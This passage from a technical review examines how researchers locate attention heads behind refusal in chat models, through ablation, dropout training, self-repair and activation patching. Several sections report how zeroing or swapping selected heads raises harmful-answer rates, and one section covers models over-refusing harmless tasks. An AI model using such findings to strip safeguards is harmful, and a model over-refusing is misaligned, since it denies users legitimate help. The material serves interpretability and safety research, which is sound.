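where $O_h^{(p)}$ is the output of head $h$ on prompt $p$. This is cheap, because one ordinary run of the model gives the score for every head. However, the score covers only what a head itself writes at that position. A head that gathers information earlier, for later components to turn into a refusal, can score close to zero.

The team tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 50 prompts from AdvBench. They ranked the heads separately for each prompt, zeroed the highest-scoring ones and generated an answer of up to 512 tokens, with no system prompt. They then used Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, to label each answer as harmful or not.

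The share of harmful answers rose substantially after a moderate number of heads were ablated. In the published examples of a model complying, 20 heads were ablated in Qwen, 40 in Llama-2 and Qwen2, and 50 in Llama-3, or between 2% and 5% of each model's heads. These counts are from single examples and are not thresholds, but they are similar in scale to the 91 heads that Yu and colleagues removed from Llama-3.1-8B in *SafeSeek*.

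The curves stop at 200 heads because the replies around that point were too short or incoherent to judge. Qwen's replies deteriorated with fewer heads ablated. The table shows the share of its replies that were vague or non-committal.

| Heads ablated in Qwen | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague replies | 0% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 46% |

On one harmful request, Qwen refused when intact and complied with 50 or 100 heads ablated. With 150 or 200 ablated, it replied that it wasn't sure what the request meant. A judge that checks only for harm would count that reply as safe. The curve can therefore level off or fall when many heads are ablated, even though the model hasn't regained any ability to recognise a harmful request.

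More seriously, the paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen heads. Removing any 50 heads damages the model somewhat, and that alone might weaken refusal. The curve shows that refusal often fails without the top-ranked heads, but not that it depends on them more than on 50 other heads.

### Training with random heads missing

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* also tests whether training can flatten the curve. The method, attention head dropout, switches off a random half of the heads in every layer while the model practises refusing. It doubles the outputs of the remaining heads so that the expected total stays the same. The training data are 256 harmful instructions with the model's own replies ($D_H$) and a set of everyday instructions, also with its own replies ($D_B$). The training minimises

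$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_H}\big[-\log \pi_{0.5}(y \mid x)\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_B}\big[-\log \pi_{0}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\beta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ when the dropout rate is $\beta$, and $\alpha = 0.2$. The everyday instructions have no dropout because their purpose is to keep the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged.

The team then computed a new refusal direction for each trained model and repeated the ablations. Harmful answers now increased much more gradually with the number of ablated heads. MMLU scores fell by only 0.8 points in Llama-2 and 1.2 in Llama-3, and the rate at which the models refused harmless but suspicious-sounding requests changed by less than 2.5 points in all four.

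The team concludes that refusal is now spread over more heads. This is plausible, but the flatter curve could have other causes. The team compared the new models with the originals, not with models given the same extra training without dropout, so practice at refusing might account for part of the gain. Dropout also zeroes heads during training, as the ablation test does, so the remaining components may simply have learned to work without them. Or the projection score may be worse at finding the important heads in the new models, in which case ablating its top 50 would reduce refusal less even if refusal were still just as concentrated. Ablating random heads before and after training would help to separate these explanations.

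### Heads that push against refusal

The projection score takes an absolute value, so a head that writes −3 along the refusal direction ranks the same as one that writes +3. Ablating the −3 head should make the model refuse more, and ablating the +3 head should make it refuse less. If both rank near the top, ablating them together may leave refusal unchanged because their effects cancel.

Yin and colleagues kept the sign. They wanted to explain the sudden drop in refusal score at the end of a reasoning model's thinking. The tokens at that point belong to a fixed template, which is identical for harmful and harmless requests, but the drop occurred only on harmful ones. Heads must therefore have brought in information from earlier tokens. To score a head, the team took its output at the drop, with the other heads in the layer set to zero, and passed it to their refusal classifier:

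$$s_h = w^{\top} \Delta h + b,$$

where $\Delta h$ is what the head alone adds to the residual stream, and $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and constant. The constant is the same for every head, so the ranking depends only on $w^{\top} \Delta h$, a projection much like the one above but with its sign intact. A small number of heads, scattered through the deeper layers, pushed clearly against refusal.

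When Yin and colleagues zeroed heads that suppress refusal, the share of harmful answers in poorly aligned models fell below 10%. Without ablation, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 31% and 32% of JailbreakBench prompts. Yin and colleagues report ablating 3% of heads, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all heads or of the suppressing ones. In a model with 1,024 heads, 3% of the total would be about 30.

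Yin and colleagues also report that ablating 10% of the heads more than doubled the classifier's refusal score. This is weaker evidence because the heads were selected for lowering that score, which makes the test close to circular. The full answers are a more independent test, but incoherent text can distort them. Gibberish isn't harmful, so it understates the effect of an ablation meant to produce harmful answers and overstates the effect of one meant to prevent them, as here. Yin and colleagues reduced this risk by rescaling the outputs to keep their size stable and by ablating at most 3% of the heads when generating answers, since larger ablations could make the text incoherent. A count of actual refusals would have been more convincing.

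If the experimenter records whether ablating a head raises or lowers refusal, the result shows whether the head suppresses or promotes refusal. But a model that already refuses everything can't refuse more, so a sweep like Kwon's can't detect heads that suppress refusal. Detecting them requires a model that sometimes complies, or a continuous measure such as the logit difference.

### Self-repair

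Kwon's zeros and the strong effects of removing groups are compatible if a model can make up for the loss of one head but not of many. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts to complete with a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is how much a layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let everything after it react.

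"The Hydra Effect" found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The effect is named after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when its old ones were cut off.

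Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so a model can develop self-repair even when no components are dropped during training. Head dropout presumably strengthens self-repair, which could also explain the flatter curves.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads, using ordinary text in place of factual prompts. They define

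$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, particularly for heads in later layers. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the model overcompensated and did better without the head. A uniform correction, such as dividing every ablation score by 0.3 to undo a 70% repair, would therefore be wrong for most heads.

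An invented example shows how this affects refusal scores. Suppose the logit difference between refusing and complying is 4.0, and several heads each contribute 1.5 towards refusal. The model picks the more probable token, so it refuses as long as the difference is above zero.

| Heads removed | Logit difference with no self-repair | Logit difference if later components restore 70% |
|---|---|---|
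| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.55 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 2.65 |
| 9 | −9.5 | −0.05 |

Removing one head changes the logit difference by 0.45, less than a third of what the head supplied, and leaves the written answer unchanged. Stopping refusal would take three missing heads without self-repair and nine with it. The table is calculated with repair fixed at 70%, which is unlikely to hold, because a large enough group of missing heads will include the ones that do the repairing. Refusal would then fail earlier and more abruptly than the table shows.

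Self-repair can also change the ranking. A head that supplies 2.0 but is 90% repaired gets an ablation score of 0.2, while an unrepaired head that supplies 0.8 scores 0.8. The second head ranks higher although it does less in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda think this is tolerable when the aim is only to find which parts matter, because a few components are usually so much more important than the rest that even a large reduction leaves them on the list. Borderline components may end up on the wrong side of the cut-off. None of these measurements involved refusal, so how much models repair refusal heads is still unknown.

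Some self-repair happens without a backup component taking over the ablated one's work. Rushing and Nanda describe a case in which an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Zeroing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, the early component's net effect.

Such cancellation may be common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that, even without ablation, each layer tends to partly cancel the output of the one before it. They saw this in five of the seven model families they examined, including Llama 3 and Qwen2 but not GPT-2 or Phi. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. If this also happens to what heads write along the refusal direction, a projection score overstates a head's contribution,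 because it includes the part that the next layer cancels. Ablation would then give the more accurate figure. With true backup, however, ablation understates the head's contribution.

### What to put in a missing head's place

Kwon, the projection study, and Yin and colleagues all removed heads by zeroing them. This eliminates the part of a head's output that varies with the prompt, but also any part that stays the same across prompts, which later layers may rely on. The resulting internal state may be one that no text could produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that models aren't trained on such states and can respond to them erratically.

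They identified one specific way in which this distorts scores. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too, and everything that remains is scaled up. The change in a token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

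Suppose a refusing token has a logit of 10, a head in the last layer contributes 0.15 of it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is then $0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.15) = -0.153$, so the logit rises by about 0.05. The ablation therefore makes the head appear to oppose refusal, even though its contribution supported refusal.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. Zeroing the head made $S/S'$ greater than 1 on every token, replacing its output with an average did so on 98.75%, and using its output from unrelated text did so on 90.66%. They estimate that this rescaling accounts for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but call the figure a rough indication. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling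 factor fixed. Yin and colleagues address a related problem with their rescaling, which keeps the size of the output stable.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of prompts. Later layers still receive the constant part of the head's output, but not the part that depends on the prompt. For refusal, the choice of prompts matters a lot. Suppose a head writes 6 along the refusal direction on harmful prompts and 4 on harmless ones. The table shows the effect of different replacements on a harmful prompt.

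| Replacement | Value written | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 |
| Mean over harmful prompts | 6 | 0 |
| Mean over an equal mix | 5 | −1 |
| Mean over harmless prompts | 4 | −2 |

Only 2 of the 6 units carry information about harm. Zeroing removes all 6, so it exaggerates the head's role in recognising harmful requests. Using an average over AdvBench alone removes nothing, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the head is irrelevant. Using the harmless average isolates the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, much as activation patching does with a single pair.

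### Random heads and damaged text

A better replacement reduces the side effects of ablation but doesn't eliminate them. Ablating the same number of random heads estimates what remains. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, included this control in a study of Qwen3-4B. Turning off this model's written reasoning leaves an empty space where the reasoning would normally go. The team selected heads that attended strongly to this space on harmful requests. Ablating these heads weakened the internal refusal signal more than ablating random heads did.

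The comparison supports the claim that the heads contribute to the signal. But Yan and colleagues read the signal from the model's internal vectors rather than its answers, so this part of their work doesn't show that the model began to comply.

For neurons in the MLP blocks, they did have a judge model grade full answers. They zeroed the neurons most strongly associated with refusal, then an equal number of random ones. They also tested mathematics. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

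| Neurons zeroed | Harmful answers | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with refusal | +13.3 | −18.2 |
| Random | −2.2 | −7.3 |

The comparison with random neurons rules out general damage as the explanation for the extra harmful answers. But ablating the selected neurons also hurt mathematics performance more than twice as much as ablating random ones, so the selected neurons aren't specific to safety. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning and safety share neurons. If ablating high-scoring heads produced the same pattern, it would mean that the score picks out generally important heads, which only a test on harmless tasks can reveal.

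Random heads are a fair comparison only if they resemble the selected ones. The layer matters, because in Kwon's results removing the first layer's attention destroyed the text, while removing a middle layer's left refusal untouched. If a ranking favours early layers and the random heads come from every layer, the selected heads will look special because of their layers. Drawing the random heads from the same layers would prevent this. Matching the size of their outputs would also help, because ablating a head that writes a larger vector does more damage. Several random draws are better than one, since a single draw could include an important head by chance.

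Coherence checks catch cases where the whole model breaks. For the 14B model, Kwon used the share of distinct tokens in a reply, which falls when the text repeats itself. This check is quick and needs no second model, but it would miss fluent replies unrelated to the request, as well as Qwen's polite requests for clarification. Sorting replies into refusals, harmful answers and everything else handles both problems, because it counts these replies separately.

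### Why one head was enough in Llama-2

Zhou and colleagues stopped most of Llama-2's refusals by ablating one head per prompt, while Kwon ablated every head of Qwen2.5-1.5B separately and found no change in refusals. The studies used different models and kinds of ablation, and may also have used different prompt templates and ways of counting refusals. The published figures allow a rough test of whether each difference explains the conflicting results.

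The kind of ablation probably accounts for most of the gap. The large effect in Llama-2 came from making the head's attention uniform. Scaling the head's values to almost zero, which is nearly the same as what Kwon did, raised the attack success rate by at most 0.07. With similar ablations, then, the gap is only between a very small effect and none. Zeroing larger groups of heads did weaken refusal in Llama-2, in both Zhou and colleagues' experiments and the projection study, which is consistent with self-repair compensating for one missing head but not for many.

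Self-repair may also explain why uniform attention is so much more damaging than zeroing. When a head is zeroed, backup heads can compensate for the missing output. With uniform attention, they may also have to counteract the head's blended output, if that output makes later layers more likely to process the request as ordinary. This conjecture would be easy to test by measuring how later heads respond to each kind of ablation.

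The chat template explains less of the difference. With Llama-2's official template, making one head's attention uniform still had about half of its headline effect. If Kwon used Qwen's chat template, as is usual with a chat model, the effects should be smaller than with a bare prompt, but not zero for all 336 heads.

The way the studies counted refusals is even less likely to explain the gap between their results. Both used lists of refusal phrases. Kwon's null result could be false only if the ablated model gave harmful answers and every one of them also contained a refusal phrase. Zhou and colleagues' broad list probably understated their effect, so scoring both studies with the same judge might even widen the gap.

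The models themselves could still differ. Uniform attention had only about half as large an effect in Vicuna as in Llama-2, although the two share a base model, so a smaller model from another developer could differ by more. Kwon's sweep didn't include uniform attention, so it can't show whether Qwen2.5-1.5B lacks a critical head or whether zeroing failed to reveal one. Repeating the 336 ablations with uniform attention, and recording the logit difference alongside the answers, would distinguish these two explanations.

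## Swapping a head's output between harmful and harmless prompts

Activation patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with the same head's output on a different prompt. A head that writes the same vector on a harmful prompt and on the paired harmless prompt therefore scores zero, even if the model can't produce a sentence without that head.

### Three runs for one head

The experimenter starts with a pair of prompts, such as "Tell me how to make a pie" and the same sentence with a weapon in place of the pie. The two should have equal numbers of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Scoring a head then takes three runs:

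1. Run the model on the harmful prompt and store the head's output.
2. Run it on the harmless prompt and note the logits for the first token of the reply.
3. Run it on the harmless prompt again, overwrite the head's output with the stored one, and let every later layer react.

All heads can share the first two runs, so scoring every head in Llama-2-7b-chat on one pair of prompts takes 1,026 runs. Heimersheim and Nanda use "source" for the prompt that supplies the output and "destination" for the prompt that receives it.

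A raw change in logits is hard to compare across prompts, because some pairs start further apart than others. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the distance between the two intact runs. With LD for the logit difference, the score is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{destination}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{source}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{destination}}}.$$

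An effect of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means this one head moved the logit difference all the way to its value on the source prompt. The effect is negative if the swap pushes the model away from the source's behaviour, and above 1 if it overshoots.

The table gives invented logits for one head and one pair of prompts.

| Run | Refusing token | Complying token | Logit difference |
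|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, intact | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Harmless prompt, intact | 9 | 15 | −6 |
| Harmless prompt, head's output from the harmful run | 10.5 | 14 | −3.5 |
| Harmful prompt, head's output from the harmless run | 13.5 | 10.5 | 3 |

In the third row, the effect is $(-3.5 + 6)/(4 + 6) = 0.25$, so swapping the head's output closes a quarter of the gap. The model would still answer, because a logit difference of −3.5 makes the complying token about 33 times as likely as the refusing one. Counting refusals would therefore give this head a score of zero. Of the 2.5-unit change in logit difference, 1.5 comes from a higher logit for the refusing token and 1.0 from a lower logit for the complying one.

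### Why the two directions differ

The last row of the table shows the opposite swap, with the harmless prompt as the source. The effect is $(3 - 4)/(-6 - 4) = 0.10$. This swap tests how far refusal in the harmful run depends on the head's original output, while the first tests how far that output is sufficient for refusal.

If the head's contribution simply added to those of the other components, both swaps would change the logit difference by the same amount, so a gap between the two effects is a sign that components interact. When the swap into the harmless run has the larger effect, as here, other components in the harmful run probably carry the same signal and compensate when the head's signal is replaced, as in the earlier OR gate. When the swap into the harmful run has the larger effect, the head's signal probably has an effect only in combination with other signals, as in an AND gate.

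Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, made both swaps in six models. They used pairs of prompts that had the same length and differed by one word, which made one of the prompts harmful. They first picked out "detection heads", the heads whose attention from the last token of the prompt to that word rose most when the word was harmful. They then swapped the outputs of these heads as a group and measured how strongly a second group, the "refusal heads", wrote along the refusal direction. The table shows how much of the gap between the harmful and neutral runs each swap explained.

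| Model | Neutral output into the harmful run | Harmful output into the neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

In every model, inserting the harmful signal had a larger effect than removing it. This is the OR pattern, and it is also consistent with self-repair. It suggests that ranking heads by patching in only one direction may be misleading. In Llama-3-8B, an experimenter who tested only removal would have concluded that the detection heads have no influence on the refusal heads.

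Chu and colleagues point out that the swap rules out the alternative explanation that the detection heads and refusal heads merely respond to the same earlier component. Everything before the detection heads stayed fixed, so any change in the refusal heads must have come from the swap. But the experiment measured only the refusal heads, not how often the models refused. Llama-3-8B's percentages are also less reliable than the others because its two intact runs were closer together, and dividing by a smaller gap magnifies noise.

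A late head can also pass a sufficiency test because of computation in earlier layers. Its input already contains the results of that computation, so inserting its output from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one can produce a refusal by itself, even if a dozen earlier components helped create that output. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that swaps in this direction find a cross-section of the mechanism, while swaps in the reverse direction find all the parts that the behaviour needs.

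A null result is harder to interpret than a change in output, because swapping one head in an AND arrangement changes nothing on its own. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, therefore overstates what a null result shows when it says that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

### Patching a single path

Ordinary activation patching gives a head one score that combines its direct and indirect effects. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit difference directly and another 2.0 by changing a later head's output in a way that favours refusal. Its score is 2.5, which doesn't show how much came from each effect.

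Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to separate the two routes. They swap one head's output but hold every other head at its value without the swap, so the new output can reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. In the example, this gives 0.5. To test the other route, they let the swapped output reach only the later head's input and run the rest of the model normally, which gives 2.0.

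*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) developed path patching on GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads. It used unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the answer, and two of those pushed against the correct name. The paper then worked backwards from these heads to the ones that fed them, and identified a circuit of 26 heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalized the technique into a way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located.

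A ranking based only on direct paths to the logits can miss heads that contribute to refusal. A head that detects harm early and passes that information to later layers may have almost no direct effect on the first token, so it would rank near the bottom. Testing every connection would solve this, but Llama-2-7b-chat has about half a million pairs of heads in different layers. In practice, researchers start at the logits and trace back only from the heads with large effects.

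### Choices that change the ranking

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the results depend on details that papers often treat as minor. They used tasks whose mechanisms other researchers had already studied, including the one with Mary and John. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

They found that measuring probability instead of the logit difference can miss heads that oppose the correct answer. After they altered the prompt, GPT-2 small gave the original name a probability of only 0.03. A swap could therefore lower that probability by at most 0.03, and a head had to lower it by about 0.027 to be detected. One of the two heads known to oppose the correct name scored −0.022 and went undetected, although the logit difference picked it up. The same should happen with refusal. A model almost never refuses a harmless prompt, so a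 swap into a harmless run can't noticeably lower the probability of refusal, and heads that suppress refusal will seem to do nothing.

The results also depend on which word differs between the two prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the subject ("John"), most combinations of method and metric identified only one of the three heads that copy the answer. When they changed the earlier names instead, nearly all combinations identified all three. By analogy, pairs that differ only in the object of the request ("a pie", "a weapon") will favour heads that respond to the object, and the ranking could omit heads that respond to a harmful verb or a stated intention.

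Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the important tokens instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda advise against this where a matching prompt is possible. In a task where the model had to choose between two names, the copying heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name without noise. With noise, they divided it almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21, so the noise had disrupted the heads as well as removing the information. It also made one early head that helps with the task appear to hurt performance.

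The effect of swapping a group of components can differ from the sum of their individual effects. Restoring several neighbouring MLP blocks together gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring them one at a time. A group of heads may likewise have an effect that no single head in it has.

Zhang and Nanda tested swaps only from the intact prompt into the altered one, and only in models of at most 6 billion parameters. None of their tasks involved refusal, so the size of each distortion is unknown for refusal.

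### Six heads in Llama-2

Before their work on the refusal direction, Arditi and Obeso used activation patching to look for the heads behind refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, all of the form "Tell me how to make" followed by an object. With this fixed wording, the two sets differed much less in topic and style than AdvBench and Alpaca do. They used the model's chat template without a system prompt and scored refusal as the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure", which separated the two sets cleanly.

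The first experiment swapped the whole residual stream from harmful runs into harmless ones, one layer and position at a time. Two of the effects were predictable. A swap at the object's position in an early layer in effect replaces the pie in the harmless prompt with the weapon from the harmful one, and a swap at the last position in a late layer replaces the finished decision about whether to refuse. Unexpectedly, a swap in between, at a template token after the end of the request, had a strong effect. That token is the same in every prompt, so attention heads must have moved information about the request there.

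When Arditi and Obeso generated a full reply with this intermediate swap in place, the model refused, but its refusal still referred to what the user had asked for. For example, it could decline to explain how to make a pie because pies might promote unhealthy eating. They infer that the model represents the task and its harmfulness separately, since they could change one without the other.

They then swapped one head's output at a time at that position and kept the six heads with a patching score above 0.005. Inserting the harmful-run outputs of all six into a harmless run made the model refuse, though they said only "kind of". Doubling the six outputs gave more explicit refusals.

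The threshold is very low. If the score is normalised in the usual way, a head could qualify by closing half a per cent of the gap. The joint swap is better evidence than the individual scores, but Arditi and Obeso illustrated it with sample replies and gave no refusal rate. Doubling also goes beyond standard activation patching, because it gives the model a signal twice as strong as any these heads produced on the harmful prompts. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that these six heads carry a signal that is sufficient for refusal when strong enough.

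The six heads are not necessary for refusal. When a reader asked whether suppressing them would make the model answer harmful requests, the researchers replied that they had tried this in two ways and the model still refused strongly. They concluded that the model has other pathways to refusal. This is another example of the OR pattern, and it is consistent with the small effects that Zhou and colleagues found in the same model when they scaled a head's values to almost zero.

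However, Arditi and Obeso could stop refusal by subtracting the six heads' average output from the residual stream. The two results are consistent if other components write along the same direction, because suppressing the six heads leaves those components' contributions in place, while subtracting from the residual stream cancels them too.

### Repeating the experiment on other models

An independent blog post, *A replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*, repeated the work on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The objects in the original prompts varied in token length, which made the results hard to interpret, so the replication used only single-token objects.

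Some of the pattern appeared again in the Gemma replication. A token just after the object again held a refusal signal, and 11 heads scored above 0.005. But the heads' signal was much less effective at controlling refusal. Adding it to the residual stream didn't cause refusals in the 2-billion-parameter model, and in the larger one it did so only when multiplied by more than 26. A difference vector did cause refusals in both models, but neither method could suppress refusal. The replication's author suspects that the metric, "Sorry" minus "Sure", loses much of the relevant information. If Gemma starts its refusals with other words, the metric would be measuring the wrong tokens.

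The six-head result is suggestive for Llama-2 but doesn't transfer well. A signal that works only at 26 times its normal strength is weak evidence of what normally triggers refusal.

Arditi and Obeso's later group reached a similar view of the whole approach. They tried to find a refusal circuit with activation patching, path patching and attribution patching. In a preview of the paper on the refusal direction, they wrote that these methods gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little real insight, so they switched from studying components to studying directions. They suggest that there may be no separate refusal circuit to find, because safety training seems to adjust circuits that already exist. The hybrid Llama-2 model is consistent with this, since it kept refusing with the base model's attention parameters.

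Larger sets of prompts have since given more reliable numbers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse in three ways: by imitating safe answers, by imitating safe answers with written reasoning, and by preference training, which contrasts a good answer with a bad one. Using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they shortlisted five heads with a gradient estimate, then measured the effect of actually swapping the outputs of those heads and of the MLP blocks.

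MLP blocks often had larger effects than attention heads. In the preference-trained Qwen3-8B, the strongest head had an effect of +0.19, while one MLP block reached +0.48. In Llama-3.1-8B trained with reasoning, a single MLP block reached +0.90. The most influential head in that model family worked against refusal, with effects of −0.33, −0.20 and −0.15 under the three kinds of training. A study that patches only heads would miss the largest effects in these models.

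Their results for Gemma-2-9B also show that a normalised effect of 0.3 doesn't mean a head supplies 30% of the refusal. Under two of the training methods, every component they tested had an effect between +0.24 and +0.47, so any five of these effects add up to more than 1. Swapping an early component also changes the later ones that use its output, and the same result is counted separately for each redundant component.

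When Nguyen and colleagues ran the preference-trained Gemma twice with the same settings, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. The normalised effect takes its 0 and 1 points from the intact runs, so instability in those runs affects every head's score.

### Flipping a refusal with one head

A harder test is whether swapping one head's output changes the model's decision. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They mainly studied over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless task because the text looks dangerous. For example, it might refuse to translate a violent sentence or say whether its tone is positive or negative.

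One head's output at the last token of a prompt the model had answered was inserted into the run for a prompt it had refused, to test whether the refusal disappeared. The three heads with the strongest effect each flipped 3 of 49 over-refusals (6.1%), and the next two flipped 2 each. None of the 15 tested heads flipped any of the 10 refusals of truly harmful prompts.

That last figure is ambiguous because the table's label, "all 15 heads", could mean that Maskey and colleagues swapped all 15 together or that they swapped each one separately and every swap failed. Their text describes only single-head swaps. A failed joint swap would mean that even swapping all 15 heads at once can't undo a refusal at that position.

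Ten prompts are too few to show that refusals of harmful prompts are harder to flip than mistaken refusals. A head that flips 6.1% of refusals would flip none out of ten about 53% of the time. The positive results are also uncertain, because the best heads in a search will look better than they are, and a few over-refusals may have been so close to the boundary that almost any disturbance would flip them. Maskey and colleagues call the results indicative and say that they don't identify the responsible circuit.

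Two design choices made large effects unlikely. The swap covered only the last token, so it could not detect the effect of heads that act at earlier positions, like the six in Llama-2. The yes-or-no outcome also hides partial effects, like that of the head in the worked example above. Recording the logit difference on the same 59 prompts would show whether these heads have no effect or one too small to change the outcome.

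The team found a much larger effect when they steered the whole residual stream at a single late layer, which reduced over-refusal from 55% to about 18%. Like the subtraction in Llama-2, this changes the combined output of many components. The result suggests that the decision is spread over more heads than swapping one at a time can affect.

### Ranking with KL divergence, then sorting by ablation

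In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) study Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using two harmful prompts that make the same request. The model usually refuses one and answers the other more often. Because the request is equally harmful in both, swapping a head's output between them isolates whatever makes the refusal fail.

Their score uses the KL divergence from the output distribution on the refused version, $P_{\text{ref}}$:

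$$\Delta = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, P_{\text{ans}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}),$$

where $P_{\text{ans}}$ is the distribution on the answered version. They interpret a large positive score as meaning that the swap brings the output back towards the refusal.

That interpretation holds only if the head's output from the refused version is put into the answered run. Zhang and Nanda, whose formula this is, define the swap that way. But the paper describes the opposite, putting one head's output from the answered version into a refused run. To see why this difference is serious, suppose the two intact distributions are 2.0 apart, head G has no influence and head J has some.

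| | Divergence after a swap into the answered run | Score | Divergence after a swap into the refused run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head G (no influence) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Head J (some influence) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With the swap as printed, the patched run starts out identical to the refusal, so a head that does nothing gets the highest score and the ranking is reversed. The published results suggest that the error is in the description, not the experiment. Deng and colleagues report that most heads caused only minor changes and a few caused pronounced ones, which matches the first pair of columns. With the printed swap, most heads would have scored near the maximum.

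It is also unclear whether the method is path patching, as the paper calls it, or ordinary activation patching. The paper says that all other components stay identical to the run without the swap. If that includes later heads, the score covers only the head's direct effect on the output. If later heads are recomputed after the swap, the method is activation patching.

Even with the right swap, the score can't distinguish heads that support refusal from heads that oppose it. If head K writes towards refusal, head L writes against it, and the answered version of the prompt shifts both by the same amount, the two heads get the same score.

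| | Push towards refusal, refused version | Push towards refusal, answered version | Change when the refused version's output goes into the answered run | Change when the head is zeroed in the answered run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head K | +3 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Head L | −1 | −3 | +2 | +3 |

Swapping the output of head K or head L between the two prompts restores refusal equally, but zeroing lowers refusal for head K and raises it for head L. The results differ because the swap measures how a head's output differs between the harmful and harmless prompts, while zeroing measures the effect of that output on one prompt.

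Deng and colleagues therefore added a second step. They took the ten heads with the highest patching scores, averaged over 100 samples, and zeroed each in turn on the answered version of the prompts. They classed a head as a safety head if zeroing it raised the attack success rate, and as a continuation head, which seems to keep the model going with the text it has been given, if zeroing it lowered the rate. GPT-4 judged replies cut off at 32 tokens, so a reply that changes course after the first sentence or two could get the wrong label.

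The table shows the attack success rate in Llama-2 with three heads of each kind zeroed. The figures for random heads are averages over three groups.

| Prompt set | No heads zeroed | Safety heads | Continuation heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

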